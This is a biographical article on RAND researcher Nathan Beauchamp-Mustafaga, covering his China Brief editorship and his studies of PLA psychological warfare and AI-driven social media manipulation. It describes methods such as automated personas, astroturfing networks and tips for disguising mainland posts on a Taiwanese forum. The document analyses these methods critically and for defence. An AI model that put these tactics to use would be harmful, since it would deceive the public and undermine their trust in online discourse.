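# Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga: from editor of China Brief to RAND analyst of the Chinese military

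## Education, China Brief and the move to RAND

Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga is an American researcher who studies China's foreign policy and armed forces. Before joining the RAND Corporation, he edited *China Brief*, a fortnightly journal on Chinese affairs that the Jamestown Foundation publishes in Washington. At RAND he wrote a 2023 report on Chinese psychological warfare, and in 2024 he testified before the commission that advises Congress on China. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) analyses a Chinese proposal for subduing Taiwan's capital, and its July 2026 byline lists him as a senior policy researcher at RAND.

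His main subject is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which include a navy, an air force and a rocket force as well as an army (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026, *Peace Disease*). The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission sets its strategy.

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its defence work for the US government, though its clients also include foundations and private firms. The National Institute of Corrections' *RAND (Santa Monica CA)* cautions that RAND's publications do not necessarily reflect the views of their sponsors. A RAND report on the PLA is therefore not a statement of American policy, but the client often has a say in which questions the researchers study.

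Beauchamp-Mustafaga's published research uses open sources, meaning material that can be obtained without secret intelligence. These are mostly Chinese military journals, books and news reports. Some are not fully open. The 2026 article on Taipei, for example, relies on a PLA journal that officially circulates only inside the Chinese military.

### Education and early posts

He earned a bachelor's degree in international affairs and Chinese language and literature from George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs, then a dual master's degree in international affairs from the London School of Economics (LSE) and Peking University. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga*, he has lived in China for more than three years, including a year each during high school, university and master's study, and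 attended seven schools in five cities there. This is probably the most useful detail in the biography, because his later work depends on reading PLA texts in the original.

The dual degree required two theses, and he wrote both on China's policy towards North Korea. *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga*, his contributor biography on the North Korea analysis website 38 North, dates from when he was finishing the degree and describes both theses. His Peking University thesis examined the bureaucratic politics of how officials formed the policy and carried it out. Studies of bureaucratic politics treat a government's policy as the product of bargaining among agencies with different interests, rather than the plan of a unified leadership. His LSE thesis covered China's leverage over North Korea and the US government's role in Beijing's policymaking and strategy towards Pyongyang.

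China supplies much of what North Korea needs, which in theory gives Beijing a great deal of leverage. Whether Beijing can use it depends partly on whether its agencies agree on what they want, and partly on what Chinese leaders expect Washington to do next.

During his studies he also held four internships. One was at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security implications of trade with China. He later testified before it. The others were at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and Peking University's Center for International and Strategic Studies. His later biographies say more vaguely that he "has also spent time with" these bodies, which a reader could easily take to mean that he held staff posts there.

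### Editing China Brief

In *About China Brief*, the Jamestown Foundation lists the journal's readers as policymakers, intelligence and military personnel, academics, journalists and business leaders, and adds that newspapers in East Asia regularly translate and reprint its articles. The journal's rules on evidence set it apart from most commentary on China. Under the foundation's present *Submission Guide*, every article must rest on Chinese-language sources, and authors should cite an official document itself rather than a news story about it. The foundation does not publish policy recommendations.

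The same guide describes the editor's work. An author sends a proposal of about 150 words with the main sources, and the editorial team accepts or declines it. The editor then returns the first draft with changes, reads the second, and either clears it for publication or asks for a third. These are today's rules, and the procedure a decade ago may have differed in detail. The issues from Beauchamp-Mustafaga's time have the same dense citations of Chinese newspapers and ministries, and each masthead listed his address for comments and questions. He also wrote some of the lead columns, titled "In a Fortnight".

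His biographies mention his editorship of the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* without dates, but the mastheads date it fairly closely. David Cohen was still editor in the issue of 22 August 2014. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had taken over by the issue of 10 September 2014, where a note under the lead column introduces him as the incoming editor and Cohen as the outgoing one. His name was on the masthead in the issues of 7 November 2014, 20 February 2015 and 2 July 2015. Peter Wood was editor by the issue of 2 October 2015.

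Beauchamp-Mustafaga was therefore editor for roughly ten to thirteen months. Wood's lead column in the Jamestown Foundation's issue of 18 September 2015 doesn't narrow that range, because Wood had also written the lead column on 2 July, when he was a research associate and Beauchamp-Mustafaga was still editor.

The column he wrote with Cohen for the September 2014 issue covers a non-military subject, a reform of college admissions that the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced six days earlier. A series of tests over three years of high school would replace the single examination at the end, the *gaokao*. Universities would take more students from inland and western provinces. The government aimed to cut the gap between the national average admission rate and that of the worst-off provinces from six percentage points to four by 2017. It would also abolish the separate admissions tracks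 for talented athletes and artists, which some parents had abused by buying certificates; a false record in swimming cost 80,000 renminbi, or about $13,000.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Cohen argued that the reform fit with Xi Jinping's campaigns against the privileges of Party insiders but would mainly hurt other people. Places at good universities are limited, so admitting more rural students would mean admitting fewer others, most likely the children of middle-class families in large cities. Senior Party families would hardly be affected, because they could influence admissions more directly or send their children abroad, as Xi had sent his daughter to Harvard. The two editors also warned that corruption could return if colleges considered applicants' moral character, as an education official had suggested they might, because such judgements are subjective.

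They then tried to work out which leader was behind the reform, but had much less evidence. No senior figure had put his name to it. The stress on fairness, a word they counted seven times in the document, pointed to Xi, while the concern for poor regions recalled his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Premier Li Keqiang, who headed the State Council and had publicly promoted its urbanisation policy the year before, was missing from the coverage. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Cohen called the politics "quite mysterious" and drew no conclusion, which seems right, since the lack of a name can reflect a factional quarrel or just that nobody important thought the announcement needed one.

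On 9 January 2015 he returned to the subject of his theses with a column in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2015), "Chinese Public Opinion and North Korea: Will Anger Lead to Policy Change?" The column considered the Chinese public, a group that studies of bureaucracies tend to leave out. He and Wood also introduced the 19 June issue of *China Brief* (2015), a special issue on the defence white paper that Beijing had published the month before.

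Much of what he edited was closer to his later work than the columns were. Four of the five pieces in the 2 July 2015 issue are about Chinese military or paramilitary matters: civilian ships with military uses, the new military strategy, nuclear policy and the border control troops. The fifth is about the Chinese debate over North Korea.

The article on strategy, by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, shows how researchers study the PLA from open sources. China's military strategic guideline sets out what kind of war the PLA should prepare for, against which opponent and in which region. The Central Military Commission usually changes it at a closed meeting and seldom publicises the decision. Fravel noticed that the 2015 white paper had dropped four Chinese characters from the old formula, changing the goal from "winning local wars under the conditions of informationization" to "winning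 informationized local wars". "Informationized" is the PLA's term for warfare in which information technology plays a central part, and the shorter wording implied that this technology now dominated the fighting.

Fravel dated the change by counting phrases in the *Liberation Army Daily*, the PLA's newspaper. The new wording had appeared 50 times, 38 of them after mid-August 2014. The old wording appeared only 13 times in that later period. He concluded that the Commission had probably changed the guideline in the summer of 2014, though elsewhere in the article he gives the date as September. The count is good evidence of when the vocabulary changed in public but weaker evidence of when the Commission decided, because months can pass between a decision and its first public mention. The key speech may stay secret for far longer. Jiang Zemin's speech introducing the 1993 guideline was not published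 until 2006.

In the September 2014 issue, Ryan D. Martinson used publicly available details about China's maritime law enforcement ships to show that an official reorganisation had given a misleading picture of who controlled them. In 2013 Beijing had merged four of its five maritime law enforcement agencies into a single coast guard, and most observers took this as a move towards central control. Drawing on Chinese reports, many of them from the newspaper *China Ocean News*, Martinson listed twenty large cutters that coastal provinces had received or would soon receive. Provinces were sending such ships into disputed waters far from their own coasts. Martinson argued that because the provinces owned the vessels and paid to run them, the central agencies had to negotiate with them over patrols.

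A year of checking arguments like these may well have moved Beauchamp-Mustafaga from Korea towards the PLA. He kept writing for the journal after he stopped editing it. In the Jamestown Foundation's issue of 2 June 2016, he and Michael S. Chase covered the first visit to China by a Japanese foreign minister in four years and argued that China, in the words of their title, "dictates terms" in the relationship. Less than a year earlier, Chase had written the article on nuclear policy in the July 2015 issue, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga edited.

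### Posts and early work at RAND

His biographies place the move to RAND after *China Brief* but give no year. He was editor until at least July 2015, so he probably moved no earlier than that.

KEI's *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga*, an undated biography from the Korea Economic Institute of America, gives his title at RAND as associate policy researcher, a junior grade. He was a policy researcher by February 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission introduced him as a witness testifying before it for the first time. He became a senior policy researcher between then and July 2026.

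When KEI published its biography, he was also a professor of policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which awards doctorates and master's degrees inside RAND. Researchers there can hold such a title alongside their main job. The RAND staff page for Beth Grill, another senior policy researcher, lists the same two roles but uses the school's newer name, the RAND School of Public Policy. The commission's 2024 biography of Beauchamp-Mustafaga omits the professorship and instead lists a nonresident fellowship at the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. His 2026 byline mentions neither position, but it is only two sentences long, so the omission does not suggest that he gave them up.

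His early reports at RAND ranged well beyond China. The bookseller Menrva Books, on its page *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga*, lists six, four of them from one project on whether the great powers could still cooperate while they competed. Separate volumes cover the Indo-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, and the "global commons", areas such as the high seas and outer space that no state owns. The project overview is called *Vanishing Trade Space*. "Trade space" here means the range of bargains that could leave both sides better off, and the title suggests that the project found this range shrinking.

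The other two reports are about what the United States does when it can strike few bargains. *Security Cooperation in a Strategic Competition* covers the training, equipment and exercises through which a country builds ties with friendly militaries. *New Directions for Projecting Land Power in the Indo-Pacific* addresses an awkward question for the US Army, the purpose of ground forces in a region that is mostly ocean. RAND usually produces studies of this size in teams, so the titles give a fair idea of the subjects he worked on but reveal little about which arguments were his.

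Korea remained among his listed interests throughout. KEI and the commission list the same six: Chinese foreign policy, Chinese military strategy, relations between China and North Korea, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), the Korean Peninsula, and "INDOPACOM posture" (where and how the US Indo-Pacific Command stations its forces). Two of these are nearly the same as his interests as a student, and a third, Chinese foreign policy, covers both.

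By 2024 the list was out of date. It did not mention psychological warfare, on which he had published a report the year before, or social media, although he had come to the commission to talk about China's use of AI there. The byline in TIME's *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Bill Marcellino*, undated but from his years as a policy researcher, is more accurate. It describes his focus as "Chinese strategies for social media manipulation", the covert use of accounts and posts to shift opinion.

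## Chinese psychological warfare and new technology

By September 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga was a policy analyst at RAND and was writing about Chinese influence operations, which are organised attempts to change what people in another country believe and do. That year he and Michael S. Chase wrote *Borrowing a Boat Out to Sea*, a report on the PLA's use of social media, for the Foreign Policy Institute at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies. His article *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019), in the 6 September issue of *China Brief*, described a new PLA concept of psychological warfare that recurs in his later work.

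### The Three Warfares and the cognitive domain

The PLA already had a framework for such work, the "Three Warfares", which it developed in the early to mid 2000s. Beauchamp-Mustafaga explained in *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023) that psychological warfare targets enemy commanders and troops, while public opinion warfare targets the enemy's wider population and opinion in other countries. Legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit the enemy's. The categories overlap, and some PLA authors still write "psychological warfare" when they mean one of the other two.

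A growing number of PLA writers divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains, instead of the traditional land, sea and air, to which armed forces later added space and cyberspace. The cognitive domain is where people perceive, judge and decide. Anything that acts on it can count as a cognitive domain operation, from a false story on Facebook to a microwave weapon that leaves soldiers confused.

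In the 2019 article, Beauchamp-Mustafaga traced the idea through three phases. The PLA took it from American writing, in particular a 2001 Department of Defense report to Congress, and its first papers, in 2005, dealt with how commanders think in wartime. From 2013 to 2016, PLA writing on the subject was defensive. PLA authors had seen protesters use social media in Iran in 2009 and then in the Arab Spring, and they feared that the United States could use the internet to undermine the Communist Party. After that, he argued, they began to write about doing the same to others, in peacetime as well as in war.

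It is debatable how much of this is new. In the 2023 report he listed four differences from older psychological warfare: larger ambitions, a wider range of targets, different tactics and more interest in new technology. Most of his evidence for the first three comes from one theorist, Zeng Huafeng of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Zeng wrote of cutting a population off from its historical memory and converting its elites to another ideology, until the country gave up its own political system without a fight. Beauchamp-Mustafaga acknowledged that Zeng was "perhaps somewhat bombastic". He pointed out that a 2006 PLA textbook had already named enemy civilians, and even countries outside the war, as targets.

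The technological difference is better supported. In his 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, he described cognitive domain operations as an attempt to bring the Three Warfares into an age of AI. But he had found no authoritative Chinese text explaining how the two concepts relate, and the PLA's official 2011 dictionary defines none of the new terms. Between 2000 and 2020, by his count, the *Liberation Army Daily* never ran more than about a dozen articles a year that used the phrase "cognitive domain operations" or a close variant. In 2019 he thought the PLA was "very likely in the early stages" of developing the capability. By 2024 he was calling cognitive domain operations the most prominent concept behind the PLA's online influence operations.

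### Base 311

The PLA's only known operational unit specialising in psychological warfare is Base 311, also called Unit 61716. It is in Fujian province, across the strait from Taiwan, and has long aimed radio and television propaganda at the island. More recently, it has also used the internet. The base belonged to the PLA's General Political Department until military reforms moved it to the Strategic Support Force, which China created in 2015 to combine cyber, space and psychological warfare, among other missions. When China dissolved that force in April 2024, the base's parent department became the new Cyberspace Force.

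Beauchamp-Mustafaga gives great weight to articles by the base's staff because they are the closest open sources come to the views of people who run operations. The most important is a 2018 paper by the base's computer engineers on the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. The engineers named Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan. They drafted the paper in May and published it in October, a month before local elections in which Taiwan's government said China had interfered.

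Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the base was probably responsible for disinformation in that election, and in 2024 he judged that the paper likely reflected preparations for it. The evidence is circumstantial. Anonymous Taiwanese security officials blamed the Strategic Support Force, but other researchers suspected Party departments or private contractors. The engineers complained that the PLA had done "little research on the technology and equipment for cognitive domain operations" on the main social platforms. That complaint is odd if a campaign was about to begin, though a crude campaign with fake accounts would hardly have needed advanced equipment.

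In a second, more practical document from 2017, a graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute explained how to post on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board similar to Reddit, without sounding like a mainlander. The student advised changing the sentence structure and vocabulary of mainland Mandarin to resemble Southern Min, the local dialect, because other users would otherwise spot the posts easily.

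Most research on online manipulation begins with suspicious accounts and works backwards to whoever runs them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that he mainly studies the "inputs", meaning the strategy and capabilities that the PLA develops beforehand, because observed behaviour gives only an incomplete and retrospective picture of intent. In *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun (2021) similarly criticised studies of the 2018 election for focusing on the effects of disinformation and neglecting how China planned it. The drawback of studying inputs through papers is that a capability may still not exist years after a paper describes it.

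### Aspiration and capability in the 2023 report

This problem is central to *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote alone and RAND published in June 2023. The Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition, sponsored the work. He completed the research in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

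He opened with a claim from November 2020, when Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, reportedly said that Chinese troops had used a microwave weapon to drive Indian soldiers off disputed hilltops, and that the Indians were vomiting within fifteen minutes. The Indian army called the claim baseless, and an Indian official described it as itself a psychological operation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga noted that Jin had also talked of "weather weapons" after floods in Henan province, and concluded that the full details would probably never come out.

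He relied on PLA textbooks for Chinese theory, chiefly those from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University. He used military journals, newspaper and television reports of exercises, patent filings and records of research grants for current research and practice. He weighed each source by the author's post and expertise, the place of publication and any government funding. He excluded an article on AI and psychological warfare by an author at Beijing Forestry University's College of Humanities because it met none of these criteria.

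PLA researchers commonly describe psychological warfare as a process with five steps. The attacker collects information on a target, creates content, transmits it, relies on the target to absorb it, and then measures the effect. The technologies in the report serve different steps:

- Big data would help mainly with collecting information and measuring effects.
- Brain imaging would show how people respond to a message.
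- Information processing would produce content, including deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio).
- Subliminal messages would work on the target below the level of awareness.
- Cognitive modelling, which simulates how a person thinks, might predict what an enemy leader would do.

He also examined older proposals for lasers, sonic weapons and holograms.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga found strong evidence of PLA development and use for only two of these capabilities, online information manipulation and lasers. The United States had accused Chinese forces of dazzling its pilots near China's base in Djibouti and over the East China Sea, and Australia had made similar accusations. He could not establish that the PLA meant the lasers as psychological warfare. The exercises he found were much more old-fashioned. In 2018 Chinese state television showed what was probably the PLA's only experimental psychological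 warfare unit dropping leaflets from drones and broadcasting folk songs from vehicles.

The rest was mostly aspiration. Brain imaging is not covert or remote, so an enemy general would have to cooperate. Subliminal messaging had received research grants and was the subject of a 2018 patent application, since withdrawn, whose title also covers a "Subconscious Health Physiotherapy Cabin". One of the main papers on cognitive modelling took its definition from a 2003 study of a self-assessment workbook for older drivers. The PLA's science and technology commission funded research on a "psycho-virus", but it also funded an article attacking the same researcher's earlier work as poor. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that much of the literature "reads as much as internal marketing pitch as serious research".

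PLA authors also complained of too few skilled staff and poor foreign-language skills, and since at least 2005 they had warned of "information islands", databases that departments do not share. China has stolen personal data on a huge scale; American prosecutors blamed PLA hackers for the 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax. It is unclear whether the psychological warfare specialists can get access to such data.

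He therefore expected most of these technologies to make little difference to China's behaviour if it acquired them. The exception was cognitive modelling, which he worried Chinese leaders might trust too much. A government that believed it could predict an American president's response might start a crisis over Taiwan, then react unpredictably when the prediction failed. This could happen even if the models were useless. But the risk depends on whether China's leaders believe in the models, and he could not tell whether the enthusiasts represented mainstream PLA thinking or were outliers competing for money.

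He sketched three futures: one in which China embraced online manipulation, one in which it came to believe it could predict its enemies, and one in which little changed. He declined to say which was most likely, but observed that PLA psychological warfare had stayed on much the same course since the mid-2000s.

Because of this uncertainty, most of his recommendations to the Department of Defense are about finding out more. He wanted it to watch for research, funding and exercises that suggested PLA interest in predicting enemy decisions, and to study the PLA's training, personnel and use of civilian companies. He also urged it to protect troops' personal data and to prepare for attacks with non-lethal weapons. The response to such an attack could be non-military, such as publishing the evidence and imposing sanctions on the manufacturers. Finally, he suggested talks with the PLA on which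 targets should be off limits, since some of its theorists wrote about targeting whole societies.

He acknowledged that the study did not test whether any of the technologies would work, compare Chinese and American thinking, or cover China's defences against psychological warfare. He also said he could have missed secret programmes.

### The Vietnam article

Most of this work concerned Taiwan and the United States, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote about a less familiar target in "Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions". The article appeared in the 21 June 2024 issue of *China Brief* (Hope, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024), and its byline already lists him as a senior policy researcher. He wrote it with Jackson Smith, a research assistant at RAND and his co-author on *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* (September 2023).

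Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith's main evidence is a 2022 master's thesis from the PLA's Information Engineering University, in which a student translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture. She said her purpose was to help China "to better conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam". PLA writers seldom name both a concept and the country they mean to use it on, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith called the thesis "unusually authoritative". They did not uncover a campaign or trace any accounts, but linked the thesis to operations because the university came under the same department as Base 311 and the student had previously attended the PLA's foreign languages university, which trains its linguists.

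Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They wrote that Base 311 researchers published more on Vietnam in 2014, when China moved an oil rig into disputed waters, but two of the three articles they cited appeared in January and April, before the rig arrived in May. They also cited Ryan Martinson's account of a 2016 Chinese naval war game that began with a similar dispute, probably with Vietnam. In it, the Chinese side used psychological attacks to try to deter the United States from stepping in, but failed.

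Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith stated that the PLA was "already planning" influence operations against Vietnam, and thought similar efforts were "likely underway" against Myanmar, India and others. They were more careful about whether student theses formed part of an organised programme, writing only that the Vietnam thesis "raises the possibility". Their claim about planning against Vietnam seems too strong. A student has good reason to present a translation as useful to the armed forces, much as the researchers in the 2023 report had reason to promote their own projects. The thesis shows that a student at a PLA university could acceptably give operations against Vietnam as an aim, but it does not show that anyone had drawn up a plan.

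The case for wider ambitions is based partly on other theses from the same university, many of them on machine translation. One student built a system for translating Indian English using social media. Another collected posts from the Twitter accounts of 30 senior Biden administration officials. About two-thirds of the translation theses from 2001 to 2022 concerned the United States or Russia, and about 6 per cent concerned Vietnam. Russia's large share suggests that these figures are not a list of targets, and the authors acknowledged that some of the work served military cooperation with Russia and Turkey.

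They inferred from this that the PLA could probably direct influence operations at almost any country, including American allies in Asia. The students' complaints suggest that language was still a constraint. Several lacked enough text to train their systems, one reported that machine translations of Japanese military writing needed human editing, and some relied on foreign tools such as Google Translate and DeepL.

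The authors argued that Washington and European governments had offered help against disinformation almost exclusively to other democracies, but that countries like Vietnam, a one-party communist state, needed it too.

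## Generative AI and the case of Li Bicheng

Beauchamp-Mustafaga expected generative AI to ease the language problems that the PLA students complained about. He made that argument in a September 2023 paper with four RAND colleagues: Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao, Jackson Smith and William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist who works on AI and disinformation. They drafted the paper in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and updated it lightly in May, so its technical details are dated. For example, they expected careful readers to catch AI images by counting fingers.

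### Three generations of manipulation

In *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (2023), Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues divided social media manipulation into three generations by the technology behind the content. In the first, simple programs posted text that people had mostly written. The accounts posted continuously and couldn't hold a conversation, so they were easy to detect.

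The second generation used early machine learning. Bots filled out their profiles with material from the internet, posted at hours when a real person would be awake, and held limited exchanges with other users. This generation also included deepfakes, such as the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his troops to surrender. Operators still had to choose between putting a lot of human labour into convincing accounts and using less labour to run accounts that looked fake.

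The authors thought generative AI would largely remove that trade-off and so begin a third generation. A large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, can write a different fluent post for each of thousands of accounts. An image model can supply the family photographs. The authors saw better false messages as only a modest advance, and worried more about fake people who chat about sport for months and mention politics now and then. Their main concern was therefore astroturfing, faking grassroots support so that an opinion looks widely shared.

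They expected astroturfing to grow dramatically, while paid promotion and crudely edited photographs might decline because generated material would be cheaper. They were unsure about memes, since a good one may still need human insight. They thought Beijing would have less reason to pay local influencers in its operations against Taiwan. Some of these influencers had given themselves away with a single blatant message.

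The line between the second and third generations is partly a matter of judgement. Beijing had reportedly already used AI-generated profile pictures and synthetic presenters from a British company, and the authors placed both in the second generation. They acknowledged in a note that older deepfakes are technically generative AI too, but considered the newer models different enough to count separately.

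They pointed out that Google Translate could already turn Chinese sentences into English, but the PLA lacked a feel for how Americans talk. They blamed this partly on China's own internet censorship, which limits what PLA staff can learn about the society they would have to imitate. A language model learns much of that from its training text. When the authors asked ChatGPT for tweets by NASCAR fans in Southern American English, the results were plausible, although the one they printed misspells the name of the driver Kyle Busch. Chinese posts aimed at Taiwan had sometimes contained a worse mistake, using the mainland's simplified characters instead of the traditional ones used in Taiwan.

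But a social media account that repeats Party slogans will not pass for an ordinary American, even if its English is fluent. Marcellino and colleagues left open whether the Party would let its operators depart from approved narratives, even in secret work abroad. They noted that its covert campaigns had mostly kept to those narratives.

They had evidence of Beijing's interest, but none that it was then using generative AI to write and publish posts. In a 2018 article, staff of Base 311, the PLA's psychological warfare unit, advised joining ordinary Facebook communities and gaining acceptance before raising politics, which is close to what the authors feared AI would do well. They also acknowledged that nobody knew how much effect influence campaigns have, however convincing the accounts. This is probably the paper's most important caveat, since almost all its predictions are about how cheaply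 and plausibly an operator can produce posts.

Their policy ideas began from the premise that rules for American models would not bind the PLA. They offered several options for debate and did not claim that any was an easy choice. These included making fake accounts harder to open, recording where authentic images come from, restricting exports of AI hardware, and talking to Beijing. Platforms could also verify every user's identity, which would directly counter the advantage of scale but could silence people who need anonymity to criticise a government.

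### The commentaries and the testimony

In October 2023 Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino made the case to general readers in a TIME article, *The U.S. Isn’t Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*. They were more confident than in the September paper, which had included a short case study of Li Bicheng, a military researcher. They now called him "the ultimate insider" and took his articles as a sign of a coming flood of AI-assisted operations.

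Their evidence of current practice was more modest. Meta, which owns Facebook, had reported that more than half a million users followed at least one fake account in a pro-Beijing network. But people still appeared to run the network, and it had achieved little. Microsoft had seen some China-affiliated actors using AI-generated images since March. To show how cheap automation had become, the two authors cited a pseudonymous researcher who had built a self-running disinformation account for $400. They urged Washington to tighten its controls on the hardware that trains large models, because finished models are much harder to regulate.

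Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote the next commentary, RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), alone. It appeared on 14 November, the day before President Biden was due to meet Xi Jinping in San Francisco. China had just published a "Global AI Governance Initiative" that opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion. "China is lying," he wrote, but he argued that Biden should take the opportunity to propose that both countries promise not to use AI to influence each other's populations.

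He didn't expect Beijing to keep such a promise, since it had broken an earlier one not to steal commercial secrets, but he wanted something to hold it to in public. The earlier promise was also public, though, and it hadn't stopped the theft, which is a problem for his proposal. He also wrote that generative AI didn't change the likelihood of Chinese interference in the 2024 elections, but would very likely make any attempt more effective. Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI, but by February 2024 he thought its focus overlooked influence operations.

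That month he testified to the U.S.-China commission on the PLA's strategy, capability and intent. On strategy, he reported that PLA writers were mainly interested in slow, subtle influence. They discussed large networks of bots, messages that would weaken support for an enemy's leaders, and public chatbots that would change how users think without their noticing. They mostly described the chatbots as a danger to China, because they expected ChatGPT to spread Western values. He found no PLA author who proposed building a biased Chinese model for foreigners, but he noted that China's censorship rules would still push its models towards Party-approved views.

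He argued that the PLA did not need the best models, since the original ChatGPT would have been more than adequate, and that it could use open models such as Falcon or the leaked version of Meta's LLaMA. Researchers at a state company that supplies the PLA's command systems had reported in April 2023 that Chinese firms were two to three years behind ChatGPT. He warned that this estimate might already be out of date.

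On intent, he told the commission that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. He suggested that open sources might not show it, that the PLA might be slow, or that it might have decided the technology was not worth pursuing. He added that researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably do such work, had published relatively little on it. Yet he introduced his recommendations by saying that the question was how quickly and successfully the PLA would adopt generative AI, not whether it would. His evidence doesn't support that much certainty, which also contradicts his suggestion that the PLA might have decided against the technology.

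He had more to report about the rest of the Chinese state. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found a pro-China network on YouTube that used AI voice-overs and drew an unusually large audience. Taiwanese officials said the Ministry of State Security had made videos with AI voices and fake hosts to attack President Tsai Ing-wen before the January 2024 election, but the videos attracted little attention. He thought the AI-generated images Microsoft had found were more likely small-scale experiments than a sign of rapid adoption.

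His most striking evidence on American elections was a 2021 article by PLA researchers. They trained models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians, then used them to predict the political leanings of 20 senators and governors and how favourable they were to China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that the research was meant to identify politicians for Beijing to support or oppose. He may be right, but the researchers said they wanted to help intelligence analysts assess American politics and the future of relations with China, and any foreign ministry would want such assessments. The article alone isn't enough to tell which purpose they had.

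He recommended that platforms label AI-generated content and that the government fund detection tools, train its employees to recognise fakes, and publish a declassified assessment after the 2024 election. He also urged Taiwan to share more of what it knew, and proposed an independent review of whether America's own information operations did more good than harm. PLA writers often cite those operations to justify the PLA's own, so he thought the United States might be provoking the behaviour it wanted to stop, for uncertain benefits.

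### One researcher's career as evidence

*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, published in October 2024, gives the fullest version of the argument. It devotes 183 pages to Li, whom the earlier texts had treated briefly. Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote it with Marcellino, Kieran Green and Sale Lilly. The title borrows from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*.

Li spent much of his career at PLA research institutions. He is now a professor at Huaqiao University and no longer lists a PLA affiliation, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that Li still wrote with PLA researchers and received PLA money. Li has worked on what he calls "online public opinion struggle" since at least 2016.

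Yang (2024) reports in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* that the authors drew on more than 220 Chinese-language journal articles and over 20 English-language conference papers. They traced Li's posts and funding, assessed whether his designs would work, and compared his views with those of other Chinese writers. This method is better than collecting alarming quotations from many writers because it shows whether one person kept pursuing an idea and who funded it. But the authors chose Li because he works on automated manipulation, so his career can't show how common that interest is in the PLA.

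Li complained that automated posts sounded mechanical. They took no account of personality, age or occupation, and platforms easily found and deleted them. He outlined a system in which a command centre sets the aim and software writes posts for many artificial personas, publishes them and adjusts as opinion changes. People would still supervise it. Chinese researchers were also building a simulated social network to test whether such posts would move opinion as intended.

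Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that Li "essentially foresaw" the rise of generative AI, but it may be fairer to say that Li described a need the technology later met. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Li published work on emotion in generated text that used a version of BERT, an older Google model. Marcellino and colleagues placed that work in their second generation.

Smith and colleagues described three phases in the Party's planning. From 2013 to 2016 it renewed its effort in online propaganda, in 2017 and 2018 it experimented with manipulating foreign social media, and from 2019 it fully embraced the practice. They argued that existing language models were good enough to run Li's system and that China was probably able to put it into operation.

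They could not show that anyone had done so. In 2019 Li wrote an article with a researcher from Base 311, soon after Taiwan had accused the PLA of interfering in its 2018 election. The co-authorship and the military funding make it plausible that his ideas reached people who run operations, but they do not connect his designs to a particular campaign. According to Yang, Li wrote in 2023 that automated posting was still inefficient and that China still relied on human labour. If he was right, no system like his was in wide use by then.

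Press accounts were less careful about this. The Washington Times (2024) said the report found that Li was leading the PLA into using AI for bot networks, and that the PLA had already begun. But the passage the newspaper quoted on current use of AI models refers to "Beijing", which could mean any part of the Chinese state. RAND's newsletter announcing the study, *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), said only that Li "may be" a leading expert.

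### The forecasts and later evidence

In 2023 the authors wrote that generative AI offered the potential to target the whole United States with tailored content by the 2024 election. In September 2024 a U.S. intelligence official told reporters that AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to The Washington Times. This assessment doesn't disprove a claim about potential, but it suggests that the authors expected the change too soon.

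The documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surfaced in 2025 and support the forecast about messengers. That April, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal papers. They describe AI personas that adapt to the person they are talking to, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, and include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) noted that GoLaxy used the Chinese firm DeepSeek's open model. This fits the expectation that China would soon have suitable technology of its own, and the documents' focus on Taiwan and Hong Kong fits the authors' view of Taiwan as Beijing's testing ground.

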